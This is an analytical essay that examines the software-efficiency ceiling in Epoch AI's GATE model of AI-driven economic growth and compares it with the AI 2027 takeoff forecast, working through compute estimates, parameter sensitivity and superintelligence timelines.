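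The next step is to count the training data. A photograph of 500 by 500 pixels contains about 4,000 patches of eight by eight pixels, and Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms could manage with 400. A thousand photographs then supply 400,000 patches. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so the total is

6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP

For comparison, Epoch AI uses ViT-Huge, an image Transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Training it took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and it classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The two FLOP figures are 10.6 OOMs apart, which Epoch AI rounds to ten.

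The error is in the value of n, which is set to 1,000, the number of categories in ImageNet. In the theorem, n is the number of training examples, and ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which relaxes several of the theorem's assumptions, uses n in the same way. Because the number of parameters and the amount of data both scale with n, correcting it multiplies the computation by 1,300 squared, or about 1.7 million. This raises the minimum to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and shrinks the gap to 4.4 OOMs.

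That is close to GATE's default, but only by coincidence. The table below repeats the calculation with other reasonable inputs but keeps Epoch AI's 400 patches per photograph.

| Value of n | Value of d | Parameters | "Minimum" training compute (FLOP) | Gap to ViT-Huge (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories (GATE) | 40 | 40,000 | 10¹¹ | 10.6 |
| 1.3 million photographs (standard ImageNet) | 40 | 52 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 |
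| 14 million photographs (full ImageNet) | 40 | 560 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 |
| 14 million photographs (full ImageNet) | 2,000 | 28 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 |
| 303 million photographs (ViT-Huge's training data) | 40 | 12 billion | 9 × 10²¹ | −0.3 |

The fourth row follows Bubeck and Sellke's own estimate. For 14 million photographs, they assumed an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values and concluded that a smooth classifier would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They knew of an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension but doubted that such figures apply directly to their theorem, because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. They, too, called the exercise "highly speculative".

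The last row shows that the formula doesn't give a true minimum. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained ViT-Huge on 303 million photographs from JFT, an internal Google dataset. If those photographs also have about 40 dimensions, the formula's minimum is twice the computation that this training actually used. The training took less because ViT-Huge has only 632 million parameters and wasn't required to fit the data smoothly.

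The theorem doesn't constrain a system that doesn't need smoothness. Even for a smooth system, about n parameters may be enough if the data don't meet the isoperimetry condition, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). With 1.3 million parameters, the gap would widen again to six OOMs.

It is also unclear whether a network that met the theorem's minimum would classify new photographs well. The theorem is about fitting training data, while the 88.55% is ViT-Huge's accuracy on photographs it had never seen. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that larger models showed their full advantage only after training on the 303 million photographs. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that a system could reach the same accuracy with a thousand photographs, or with 1.3 million after the correction.

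Even if the calculation were sound, it would need adjusting for the baseline year, because ViT-Huge dates from 2020 and GATE counts software gains from 2025. At the 0.4 OOM a year that Epoch AI assumes for past progress, developers would have closed about 1.7 OOMs of the gap before the simulation begins. Sorting photographs is also a narrow task, and may be a poor guide to how little compute developers could use to train AI to do every job in the economy.

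### The brain as an upper end

The second argument is Davidson's human-lifetime comparison, which puts the limit twelve OOMs above 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI uses it for the top of its range and concedes that algorithms might eventually be more efficient than the brain.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the brain to argue for a high ceiling. It estimates very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and says the upper limit is probably far beyond the brain. If the 100,000 figure is right, GATE's default ceiling would leave AI learning at most a tenth as efficiently as a person, however much the planner spent on research. That could be true of today's methods, but it would be a surprising limit on all possible software, since the brain shows that more efficient learning is possible.

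### Ten years of progress, and ten more

The default comes from the third argument. Epoch AI puts past algorithmic progress in language models and computer vision at 0.4 OOM a year, or about four OOMs since 2014, and finds it "broadly reasonable" to give another four a probability above 50%.

The estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times, or 4.3 OOMs.

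That figure is very uncertain, because the 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about two months to 22. Over nine years, a halving time of 22 months gives a gain of 1.5 OOMs and one of two months gives 16. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end and call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, the gain that GATE's default allows for the future. They think this is partly because early researchers rarely trained very large models, so there is little to compare today's small models with.

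Ho and colleagues' method also couldn't have detected an approaching ceiling. They assumed steady exponential progress by fitting an equation in which better algorithms multiply the effective size of a model and its dataset by a constant factor each year. They checked whether the rate changed after particular years and found no strong evidence of a dramatic speed-up, but they warn that the test had little statistical power. It could easily have missed a gradual slowdown of the kind that GATE's damping factor describes.

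Some of the past progress also depended on growing computing power, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is larger in bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a better method for adjusting parameters, by contrast, gave about the same benefit at every scale. But if much of the trend came from designs that help mainly in large runs, extending it for another four OOMs assumes that training runs also keep growing.

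The extrapolation also fits poorly with GATE's initial growth rate. Epoch AI assumed that efficiency doubles every 16 months, reasoning that progress towards automating all tasks is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. At that rate, software would have gained only about 2.3 OOMs in the ten years before 2025. Expecting as much progress again would suggest a figure of 2.3 OOMs instead of four.

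Newer estimates of the rate are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of about 4.5 months for training efficiency, which is 0.8 OOM a year. If that pace has held since the start of 2025, developers have already used about 1.5 of GATE's four OOMs and would use the rest in about three years at the same pace. But the data are too noisy to rely on any one figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

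### Can a likely gain serve as a maximum?

If the extrapolation is right and software has a 60% chance of gaining at least four more OOMs, there is at least a 60% chance that the true limit is higher than GATE's default, because software can't pass its own limit. The probability could be higher still, since progress might stop short of the limit for lack of money or data, so the extrapolation doesn't establish where the limit is.

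Epoch AI could reply that it needed a central estimate and that four OOMs is a reasonable median. A simple rule of thumb supports this. If progress has covered four OOMs and there is no reason to think today is an unusual point in its history, there is a 50% chance it will cover at least four more. The same rule gives a one-in-three chance of more than eight further OOMs and a one-in-four chance of more than twelve. A single default run can't represent this good chance of a much higher ceiling, even if its median is reasonable.

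Epoch AI's revised range also suggests a ceiling higher than the default. Spreading probability evenly over the OOMs between 100 and 10¹² gives a median of seven OOMs and an 80% chance that the ceiling is above four. Epoch AI doesn't claim that every value in the range is equally likely, but it would need a reason to put as much probability near the bottom as the default implies.

The damping factor makes the mismatch worse. The extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its past rate until software has gained another four OOMs, which would take ten years at 0.4 OOM a year. With GATE's default damping, software gains only 2.5 OOMs in those ten years, even before accounting for fishing out. For software to keep at least half of its growth rate after a four-OOM gain, the ceiling would have to be at least eight OOMs.

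### A limit on deep learning or on all software?

A low ceiling is easier to defend if it applies only to today's methods. The GATE paper defines S_max as the maximum efficiency of AI algorithms "based on the current paradigm of deep learning". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of an algorithmic paradigm from those of intelligence itself, and points out that even an optimal neural network might achieve far less than other methods could with the same computation. Progress could also stall earlier because the training data lack information that AI would need. On this view, four OOMs might be about right for deep learning, even if the brain shows that something better is possible.

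The evidence doesn't quite fit that narrower definition, however. The brain isn't an example of deep learning, so it can't show how far deep learning could go. The trend since 2014 does come from deep learning, but part of it comes from a change of design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain, or about 1.8 of the four OOMs, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Expecting the next four OOMs to arrive at the same rate means expecting more changes of that size.

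A limit on current methods also applies only while those methods remain in use. GATE's planner invests in software research throughout the period in which AI takes over the economy's tasks, and some of that research would presumably go into looking for alternatives to deep learning. Epoch AI's later documentation still ties the hardware ceiling to conventional chips but no longer ties the software ceiling, S_max, to deep learning. It now defines S_max as the maximum efficiency of AI algorithms and keeps the default of 10,000.

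## Does GATE's ceiling affect its simulated trajectories?

GATE's software ceiling slows software progress from the first few years of a simulation, although software probably stays well below the ceiling for decades. How much this delays full automation depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which the parameter φ controls. With the GATE paper's value of φ and constant research spending, software improves so slowly that after twenty years developers would need less than three times as much physical compute with the ceiling as without it. With the value in Epoch AI's later documentation and far higher research spending, they could need about 200 times as much.

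These figures come from simplified calculations with GATE's software equations. The calculations leave out the planner's choices and the feedback from economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) and the announcement of *GATE* both report results from the full model, but neither gives the path of software efficiency or compares runs with different ceilings.

### Software growth at constant spending

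Suppose the planner keeps spending on software research at its initial level in *GATE*, $5 billion a year. Software efficiency starts at 1 and grows at 70% a year to begin with, and φ is 0.32. With no ceiling, the growth law gives

S(t) = (1 + 0.32 × 0.7 × t)^(1/0.32)

After ten years the expression in brackets is 3.24, and efficiency is 39. With a ceiling, the damping factor also reduces the growth rate, and the equation has to be solved numerically.

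| Software ceiling | Efficiency after 10 years | Efficiency after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 26 |
| 10⁴ (default) | 24 | 80 |
| 10⁸ | 31 | 127 |
| None | 39 | 204 |

The default ceiling starts to slow growth early. The damping factor falls below 0.9 in the second year, reaching 0.66 after ten years and 0.52 after twenty. By then software grows at 9% a year, compared with the 17% that fishing out alone would allow at the same efficiency.

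Yet software is still two orders of magnitude below the ceiling after twenty years. If spending never rose, software would take more than 500 years to come within a tenth of an order of magnitude of the ceiling, and GATE normally simulates only 80 years. The ceiling therefore slows growth noticeably, but software does not reach it.

GATE solves its equations in one-year steps. Applying the growth rate once a year lowers the ten-year figures to 21 with the default ceiling and 31 without one, which leaves a similar gap.

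### Why extra spending makes little difference

The planner can spend more than $5 billion a year, but the growth rate rises only with spending to the power λ, which is 0.14. Once software efficiency has reached 100, restoring the initial growth rate of 70% takes about 37,000 times the initial spending, or $190 trillion a year, without a ceiling, and about 5 million times the initial spending with the default ceiling. World output in GATE starts at $110 trillion, so neither is affordable at first.

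The ceiling is so expensive to overcome because λ is low. To make up for a damping factor D, the planner has to multiply spending by (1/D)^(1/λ). Offsetting a factor of one half takes 140 times the spending at GATE's λ, but would take only about 6 times the spending if λ were 0.4 and twice the spending if it were 1. The table applies the same calculation to a software efficiency of 100.

| λ | φ | Yearly spending to restore 70% growth, no ceiling | With a ceiling of 10⁴ |
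|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.32 (GATE paper) | $190 trillion | $26,000 trillion |
| 0.14 | 0.112 (later documentation) | $200 billion | $28 trillion |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | $200 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 1 | 0.32 | $22 billion | $44 billion |

Epoch AI gets 0.14 by multiplying two numbers. The first is 0.4, an estimate of how research on the chess program Stockfish responded to more human labour. The second is 0.35, an adjustment for the part of a bigger research budget that goes into higher prices instead of more research.

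That adjustment makes sense while human researchers are scarce. It is harder to defend once AI does most of the research, because developers can then add researchers by running more copies. Chips could become the scarce input instead, but GATE already accounts for that separately. If λ rose towards 0.4 as AI took over the research, the planner could make up for the ceiling with far less money, but GATE keeps λ fixed.

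The same adjustment explains why the two values of φ differ. The GATE paper divides 0.4 by its estimated returns of 1.25 to get a φ of 0.32, but then uses a λ of 0.14 in the growth equation. The returns to spending in that equation are therefore 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. The later documentation applies the 1.25 to spending itself, which implies a φ of 0.112.

With the later value and no ceiling, restoring 70% growth would cost $200 billion a year, about as much as GATE's initial investment in chips. The ceiling raises that cost to a quarter of world output. Under these settings, the ceiling does much more than fishing out to make fast software progress unaffordable.

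The next table shows what happens if the planner immediately raises spending on software research to 1% of initial world output, or $1.1 trillion a year, and keeps it there. This is 220 times the initial spending, but it only roughly doubles the growth rate at any given level of efficiency.

| Yearly research spending | φ | After 10 years: no ceiling | Ceiling of 10⁴ | After 20 years: no ceiling | Ceiling of 10⁴ |
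|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.32 | 39 | 24 | 204 | 80 |
| $1.1 trillion | 0.32 | 240 | 90 | 1,600 | 310 |
| $5 billion | 0.112 | 180 | 60 | 4,500 | 360 |
| $1.1 trillion | 0.112 | 6,400 | 420 | 490,000 | 2,200 |

The ceiling lowers efficiency most where software would otherwise improve fastest. In the last row, it lowers efficiency after twenty years by a factor of more than 200. Even there, efficiency is still less than a quarter of the ceiling, and it would need about 50 years to come within a tenth of an OOM of it.

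### How much must physical compute supply?

GATE's largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and automating every task takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Software could help close this gap of 10.8 OOMs.

Inference, the computation an AI system uses while it works, can close part of the gap. In GATE, two extra OOMs of inference can replace one OOM of training, and inference can rise by at most five OOMs, so it can cover 2.5 OOMs of the gap. That leaves 8.3 for training. Software can supply at most four of these, so physical training compute must grow by at least 4.3 OOMs, to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

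The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the GATE paper's range. It also shows how much physical compute developers would need with the software they would actually have after twenty years if research spending stayed at $5 billion a year and φ were 0.32.

| Ceiling | Physical training compute with software at the ceiling | With software after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10³² FLOP (6.6 OOMs above the initial run) | 4 × 10³² FLOP (6.9 OOMs) |
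| 10⁴ | 10³⁰ FLOP (4.3 OOMs) | 1.2 × 10³² FLOP (6.4 OOMs) |
| 10⁸ | 10²⁶ FLOP (0.3 OOMs) | 8 × 10³¹ FLOP (6.2 OOMs) |
| None | No minimum | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP (6.0 OOMs) |

In this example, raising the ceiling from 50 to 10⁸ reduces the physical compute needed by a factor of five. This is far less than the factor of two million implied by the middle column, because software is still well below the higher ceiling after twenty years.

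These figures are still optimistic because GATE counts each year's addition to the training run at that year's software efficiency. Later algorithms do not improve earlier training, so the early part of the run contributes less than the table assumes.

Relying on extra inference also helps less than the budget suggests. GATE assumes that a digital worker on the hardest task needs at least 10²⁴ effective FLOP a year. If developers rely on extra inference to its limit, that minimum rises to 10²⁹, ten times all the compute that GATE initially has for running AI, so the task would become automatable long before anyone had enough compute to automate it.

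### Do GATE's hardware limits matter first?

The planner can enlarge the training run quickly at the start. The initial run equals 0.5% of the 10²⁸ FLOP that GATE has available each year for running AI, so spending a year of that compute on training would make the run 2.3 OOMs larger. After that, growth has to come from more and better chips.

*GATE* caps hardware efficiency at 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar. Efficiency starts at 10¹⁸, based on the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. For the maximum, Epoch AI assumes that conventional chips could eventually perform 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule and that electricity could fall to a cent per kilowatt-hour.

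This estimate mixes two levels of numerical precision. The figure of 5 × 10¹⁵ is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100's starting figure roughly matches its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which takes more energy. By the paper's own conversion, 16-bit arithmetic would reach only about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. Using 16-bit arithmetic for both figures would put the maximum closer to 10²², leaving four OOMs of hardware headroom instead of five.

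Even with five OOMs of headroom, the limit slows hardware progress about as much as the ceiling slows software progress. If spending on hardware research stayed at its initial $100 billion a year, hardware efficiency would rise 47-fold in twenty years with the limit and 98-fold without it. The corresponding figures for software are 80-fold with the ceiling and 204-fold without it.

The limit on total physical compute, by contrast, hardly matters before full automation. GATE caps it at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, assuming that computing could use 1% of the energy the Earth radiates into space. Even the lowest cap in the paper's range, 8.6 × 10³⁴, would allow over 200 times as much computation in one year as the largest training run in the table above used.

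GATE leaves out another physical limit that could matter much sooner, the time it takes to move data between chips. According to the paper, this could severely restrict training runs somewhere beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. With twenty years of software progress at constant spending, full automation would take a run above that range whatever the ceiling. With faster software progress, the ceiling could determine whether data movement restricts the run. In the case with a φ of 0.112 and $1.1 trillion a year of research, developers would need a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP without the ceiling, near the bottom of the range, and 4.5 × 10³⁰ with it, near the top.

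### What the full model predicts

The full model's results are much more dramatic than constant research spending would suggest. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* says investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its current share. It also says the world could gather enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks, even with modest returns to research. During automation, economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

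Potlogea and Ho report growth of 23% in 2027 under GATE's default settings, which they consider extremely unlikely to be correct. The model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but it exceeds 30% only when roughly 50–70% of tasks are automated.

The ceiling can have little direct effect on the growth predicted for 2027. In the simplified calculation, software efficiency after two years is 3.0 with the ceiling and 3.2 without it.

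The ceiling also does little to prevent 30% automation. Under GATE's default settings, reaching that level takes a training run of about 10²⁹·⁴ effective FLOP if developers use all the extra inference the model allows. This is 3.7 OOMs above the initial run, and shifting existing compute to training could supply 2.3 of them. The remaining 1.4 OOMs must come from software and chips. After five years, software would supply about 0.9 OOM with the ceiling and 1.0 without it.

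Full automation takes another 4.6 OOMs of effective training compute, so the ceiling has more time to affect it. With constant research spending and a φ of 0.32, the ceiling raises the physical compute needed after twenty years by a factor of 2.5. Developers would make up the difference in about ten months if physical compute were then growing threefold a year, or in a little over two years if it were growing 50% a year. With a φ of 0.112 and research spending of $1.1 trillion a year, the factor is about 220, and making up the difference would take five years at the faster growth rate and thirteen at the slower one.

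GATE makes rapid expansion of the chip stock very expensive, so the planner can't avoid the delay just by buying more chips. If the initial stock provides 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the initial investment of $200 billion adds about 130% of that stock a year. Spending $25 trillion, 125 times as much, raises that rate only to about 540%.

The effect of a different ceiling on investment is harder to predict. If software is less efficient, developers have a reason to spend more, because they need more chips to automate a given task, but also a reason to spend less, because each chip produces less.

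Some indirect evidence suggests that the ceiling has little effect on initial investment. Potlogea and Ho tested an optional setting that lowers the payoff to software and hardware research, to represent benefits that go to a developer's competitors. It barely changed AI investment in 2025, whereas adding uncertainty about how much work AI can automate reduced investment to about 15% of world output. A lower software ceiling also reduces the payoff to research, so it might have a similarly small effect. But the test is weak, because the setting divides the effect of research spending by ten, which with λ at 0.14 lowers growth in efficiency by only 28%.

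In Epoch AI's experience, the parameters that matter most in GATE are the AGI training requirement, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch AI doesn't list the ceiling among them, though it reduces the growth that research can produce. Epoch AI said it planned to release a sensitivity analysis, which could show how much of the effect of software research depends on the ceiling.

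### Would removing the ceiling allow a software explosion?

Removing the ceiling would not be enough to produce a rapid, self-sustaining rise in software efficiency. Potlogea and Ho say that software efficiency in GATE could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, for example over 1,000% a year. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in the model.

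The low value of λ explains why. Without fishing out or the ceiling, a hundredfold gain in the first year would require about 6.6 times the initial growth rate, and therefore around 700,000 times the initial research spending. This would cost the planner $3,500 trillion, over 30 times world output. A tenfold gain would still cost about $25 trillion.

In Davidson's model, better software directly adds AI researchers. In GATE, it helps research only by raising economic output, part of which the planner can spend on research. This link is much slower and weaker, and a higher ceiling would not change it. Greenblatt found that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and he suspected that no available settings could make the two match.

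### How reliable is the simulation?

Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not its own predictions. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns and considers the numbers much less reliable. It also warns in the later documentation that GATE probably predicts poorly close to and after full automation, when software would have had the most time to approach its ceiling. In the model, training stops once AI can do every human task, because further training has nothing left to automate.

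Numerical errors could also hide an effect of the ceiling or create a false one. GATE's solver adjusts the planner's decisions bit by bit until further changes no longer improve the result. It has to solve for five decisions per year, usually over 160 years, or about 800 numbers at once. It can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but isn't the best overall.

GATE has two built-in checks on whether its solution is the best plan. It solves a simpler version of the model with far fewer decisions, and if that plan does better, the main solution must be wrong. It also solves the model with a slightly different measure of the household's welfare, to see whether that leads to a better plan.

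Problems remain despite these checks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the solver a "clunky variant of gradient descent" and says that GATE's optional features can make simulations especially unstable. When its author asked an AI coding agent to rebuild GATE, many of the replica's predictions differed vastly from the official ones, which suggested an error in the rebuild.

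A test of the ceiling should therefore include several intermediate values. A real effect should grow steadily as the ceiling rises, while a solver error would more likely appear as an irregular jump.

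## Does the AI 2027 takeoff forecast contain a ceiling at all?

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast sets no ceiling on software efficiency or research ability, either in its formulas or in its appendix. It accepts that limits exist but predicts that they lie too far above human ability to affect its scenario. It allows for research getting stuck only by giving very wide ranges for how long the research could take.

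Those ranges partly substitute for a ceiling, since they put at least a 10% chance on superintelligence arriving after 2100. An explicit ceiling could still matter more than the AI 2027 takeoff forecast suggests. The forecast estimates that the best possible AI would choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans. If the true figure were exactly 1,000, and progress slowed gradually on the way there, as in Davidson's model, the median takeoff would last about twice as long.

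### How the forecast works

AI 2027 is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its AI research during 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long the company would take to reach superintelligence with no increase in training compute.

A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, a skill the forecast calls research taste. Both work 30 times as fast as the people they match, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best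 professionals at every cognitive task.

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how long human researchers would need to cross it with a fixed supply of chips and no help from the new AI. They then shorten that time by the progress multiplier, which they put at 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman researcher, 250 for a superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. The multiplier rises exponentially between milestones, so if humans would need T years, the company needs

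calendar time = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap. With the median inputs, this formula closely reproduces the published results.

| From | To | Human-only years, median (80% interval) | Multiplier | Years from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
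| Superhuman researcher | Superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher | Superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The published figure in the top row is lower because the AI 2027 takeoff forecast also gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The multiplier compares humans and AIs at the same stage of research, when the same easy discoveries have already been made. Diminishing returns must therefore be included in the estimate of the time humans would need without AI help, and so would a ceiling. If software alone could never reach a milestone on the available chips, that time would be infinite.

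### A power law without a maximum

The four years between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher come mostly from intuition about what the coder might lack. For the step to a superintelligent researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a rule adapted from Davidson. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the AIs' research ability by a fixed amount:

research ability = A × E^r

E is cumulative effort, A is a constant, and r is the number of doublings of ability per doubling of effort. For any positive r, ability keeps growing as long as effort does.

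The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that the company has accumulated about ten years of research, at its 2025 pace, by the time AI matches its median researcher. In the main case, humans would need another five years to produce a superhuman researcher, so cumulative effort grows from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. The step to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so effort must grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, or 2.25, from 15 years to 33.75, which adds about 19 years. In the alternative case, humans need ten years instead of five. Effort doubles from 10 to 20 years, then has to quadruple to 80, which takes 60 years.

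The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses the same rule to estimate how long humans alone would take to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. It assumes this jump is 1.5 times as large as the previous one, which gives 80 years in the main case and a median of 95 years in the full simulation.

These numbers imply high returns. In the main case, 50% more effort raises the progress multiplier fivefold, which makes r about 4. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* found that the forecast implied an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so each doubling of the multiplier took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. If doublings kept shortening at this rate past superintelligence, an endless series of them would take only 3.3 times as long as the first, and the multiplier would reach infinity at a finite date.

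The drop in r is the closest thing in the forecast to a damping factor, and it partly reflects manual adjustments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect returns to fall as AI approaches "the limits of intelligence". To allow for this, they raised the size of the final jump from 1.25 to 1.5 and lowered the multiplier for superintelligence, which would otherwise have been about 4,400, to 2,000. These adjustments make the last stretch harder but don't place the limits at any particular level.

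The appendix mentions an earlier model by Lifland that may have had an implicit ceiling. *Pseudocode for the model*, which appears to describe it, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each of which would multiply algorithmic efficiency by some amount. If researchers can use each experiment only once, the product of all 10,000 gains is the highest efficiency they could reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach promising but hadn't found time to explore it in detail.

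### Long tails in place of a ceiling

Small disagreements about the early steps become much larger in later ones. The takeoff forecast's 80% interval for the time from a median to a superhuman researcher runs from 1 to 25 years. Under the power law, 1 year gives 2.3 years for the next step and 25 years gives 394, close to the published upper end of 380. The final step compounds this uncertainty with uncertainty about the size of the jump, so its interval reaches a million years.

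The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses very long research times to represent the possibility that superintelligence never arrives, whereas a model with a ceiling would give that outcome its own probability. The multiplier shortens a million years of human research to about 1,700 calendar years. Superintelligence arrives after 2100 only if the last step would take humans more than about 43,000 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get these dates, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027:

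| Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The forecast's published interval for the time from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher has an upper end of 56 years, which is probably a misprint for 5.6. A figure of 56 years doesn't fit with a date of 2034, and the formula gives 5.9 years.

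The upper tail assumes that training compute stays at its 2027 level, so it isn't a realistic prediction for the end of the century. If software progress stalled for decades, developers would have plenty of time to build more chips. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast says its 90th percentile for the final step is probably too high, though it considers it conceivable that software progress alone would slow dramatically before superintelligence. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave much less weight to getting stuck. Their combined estimate was that humans alone would take 11.5 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, with an upper end of 27 years, compared with 380 in the takeoff forecast.

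In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask how many years humans alone would need. Some of the estimates came from Kokotajlo's ideas, which Lifland roughly extended to the later milestones.

The method also works only if human researchers would eventually reach every milestone by themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AIs may eventually make discoveries that unaided humans never would, which would make the progress multiplier infinite. The human-only time for such a discovery would also be infinite, and dividing it by an infinite multiplier gives no answer.

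### How good is the case for a thousandfold headroom?

Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments. They see no sharply diminishing returns at the top of the human range, and no reason to believe humans are near the limits of general intelligence.

The main evidence about the human range is a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. Going from the best human to a thousandfold improvement would take almost six more steps of 3.25 times each. The survey is weak evidence that those steps are possible, because it consists of eight guesses about differences within the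 human range.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast suggests that a thousand Earths, or a million, would produce someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best researcher. That figure depends heavily on how research taste is distributed. Elsewhere, the forecast assumes that research ability within the company follows a lognormal distribution. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers and the best has 3.25 times the taste of the median. With a million times as many researchers, a lognormal distribution would make the best only about three times as good as before. A power law fitted to the same two points has a heavier tail and gives a factor of about 14. A tenfold gain is therefore possible, but it requires a heavier tail than the lognormal distribution the forecast assumes elsewhere.

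The forecast also draws an analogy with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that lends some support to GATE's default. Applied to skill, the rule suggests that the unseen part of the range is comparable in size to the part already seen. The chance of another factor of 1,000 above the best human therefore depends on where the range starts. It is about one in seven if the range starts at the company's median researcher, and between one in four and one in three if it starts at the median AI researcher worldwide. The forecast's guess is that the company's median researcher already has 3 to 10 times the research taste of the worldwide median. By this rule, a further factor of 1,000 is a serious possibility, but not likely enough to treat as a lower bound.

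Designing minds from scratch might add much more, because engineers can change an AI's size, architecture and learning algorithm in ways that human biology doesn't allow. This is a sensible reason to expect room above the best possible human, but the AI 2027 takeoff forecast has no way to measure it. The forecast compares the problem to that of a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

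Lifland's earlier model shows one way that the gains from research taste could run out. In that model, a team with taste T draws T experiments at random from a pool and runs the best one, so if the pool holds 10,000 experiments, raising T above 10,000 gains nothing. Suppose the best human teams have a T of 10 and the value of experiments follows a lognormal distribution. A team that always found the best experiment in the pool could then do 1,000 times better than the best human teams only if an experiment one standard deviation above the median were worth about 20 times the median one, which would make the pool remarkably uneven. This test may be too strict, because a real AI could also invent experiments that no human would have put in the pool.

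A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised a similar doubt about extrapolating taste, saying they had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the human median could find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the modellers replied that the successor model includes limits on taste, which slow its growth at high levels.

### Headroom in taste and headroom in software

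Even if AI could choose experiments 1,000 times as well as people, software might have much less room to improve. As an extreme example, Lifland told AXRP that an AI that could speed up today's research a million times would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their maximum efficiency.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give three reasons to think software will still be far from physical limits when AI takes over AI research. AIs may still learn less efficiently than people at that point, human researchers vary widely in skill, and the brain has known inefficiencies. The comparison with human learning bears most directly on software, but they say only that AIs may be behind and don't estimate the gap.

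The AI 2027 takeoff forecast calls GATE's default ceiling of 10,000 "far too low", but doesn't propose a figure of its own. It gives the default in Davidson's model as 10¹², which matches Epoch AI's account of that model.

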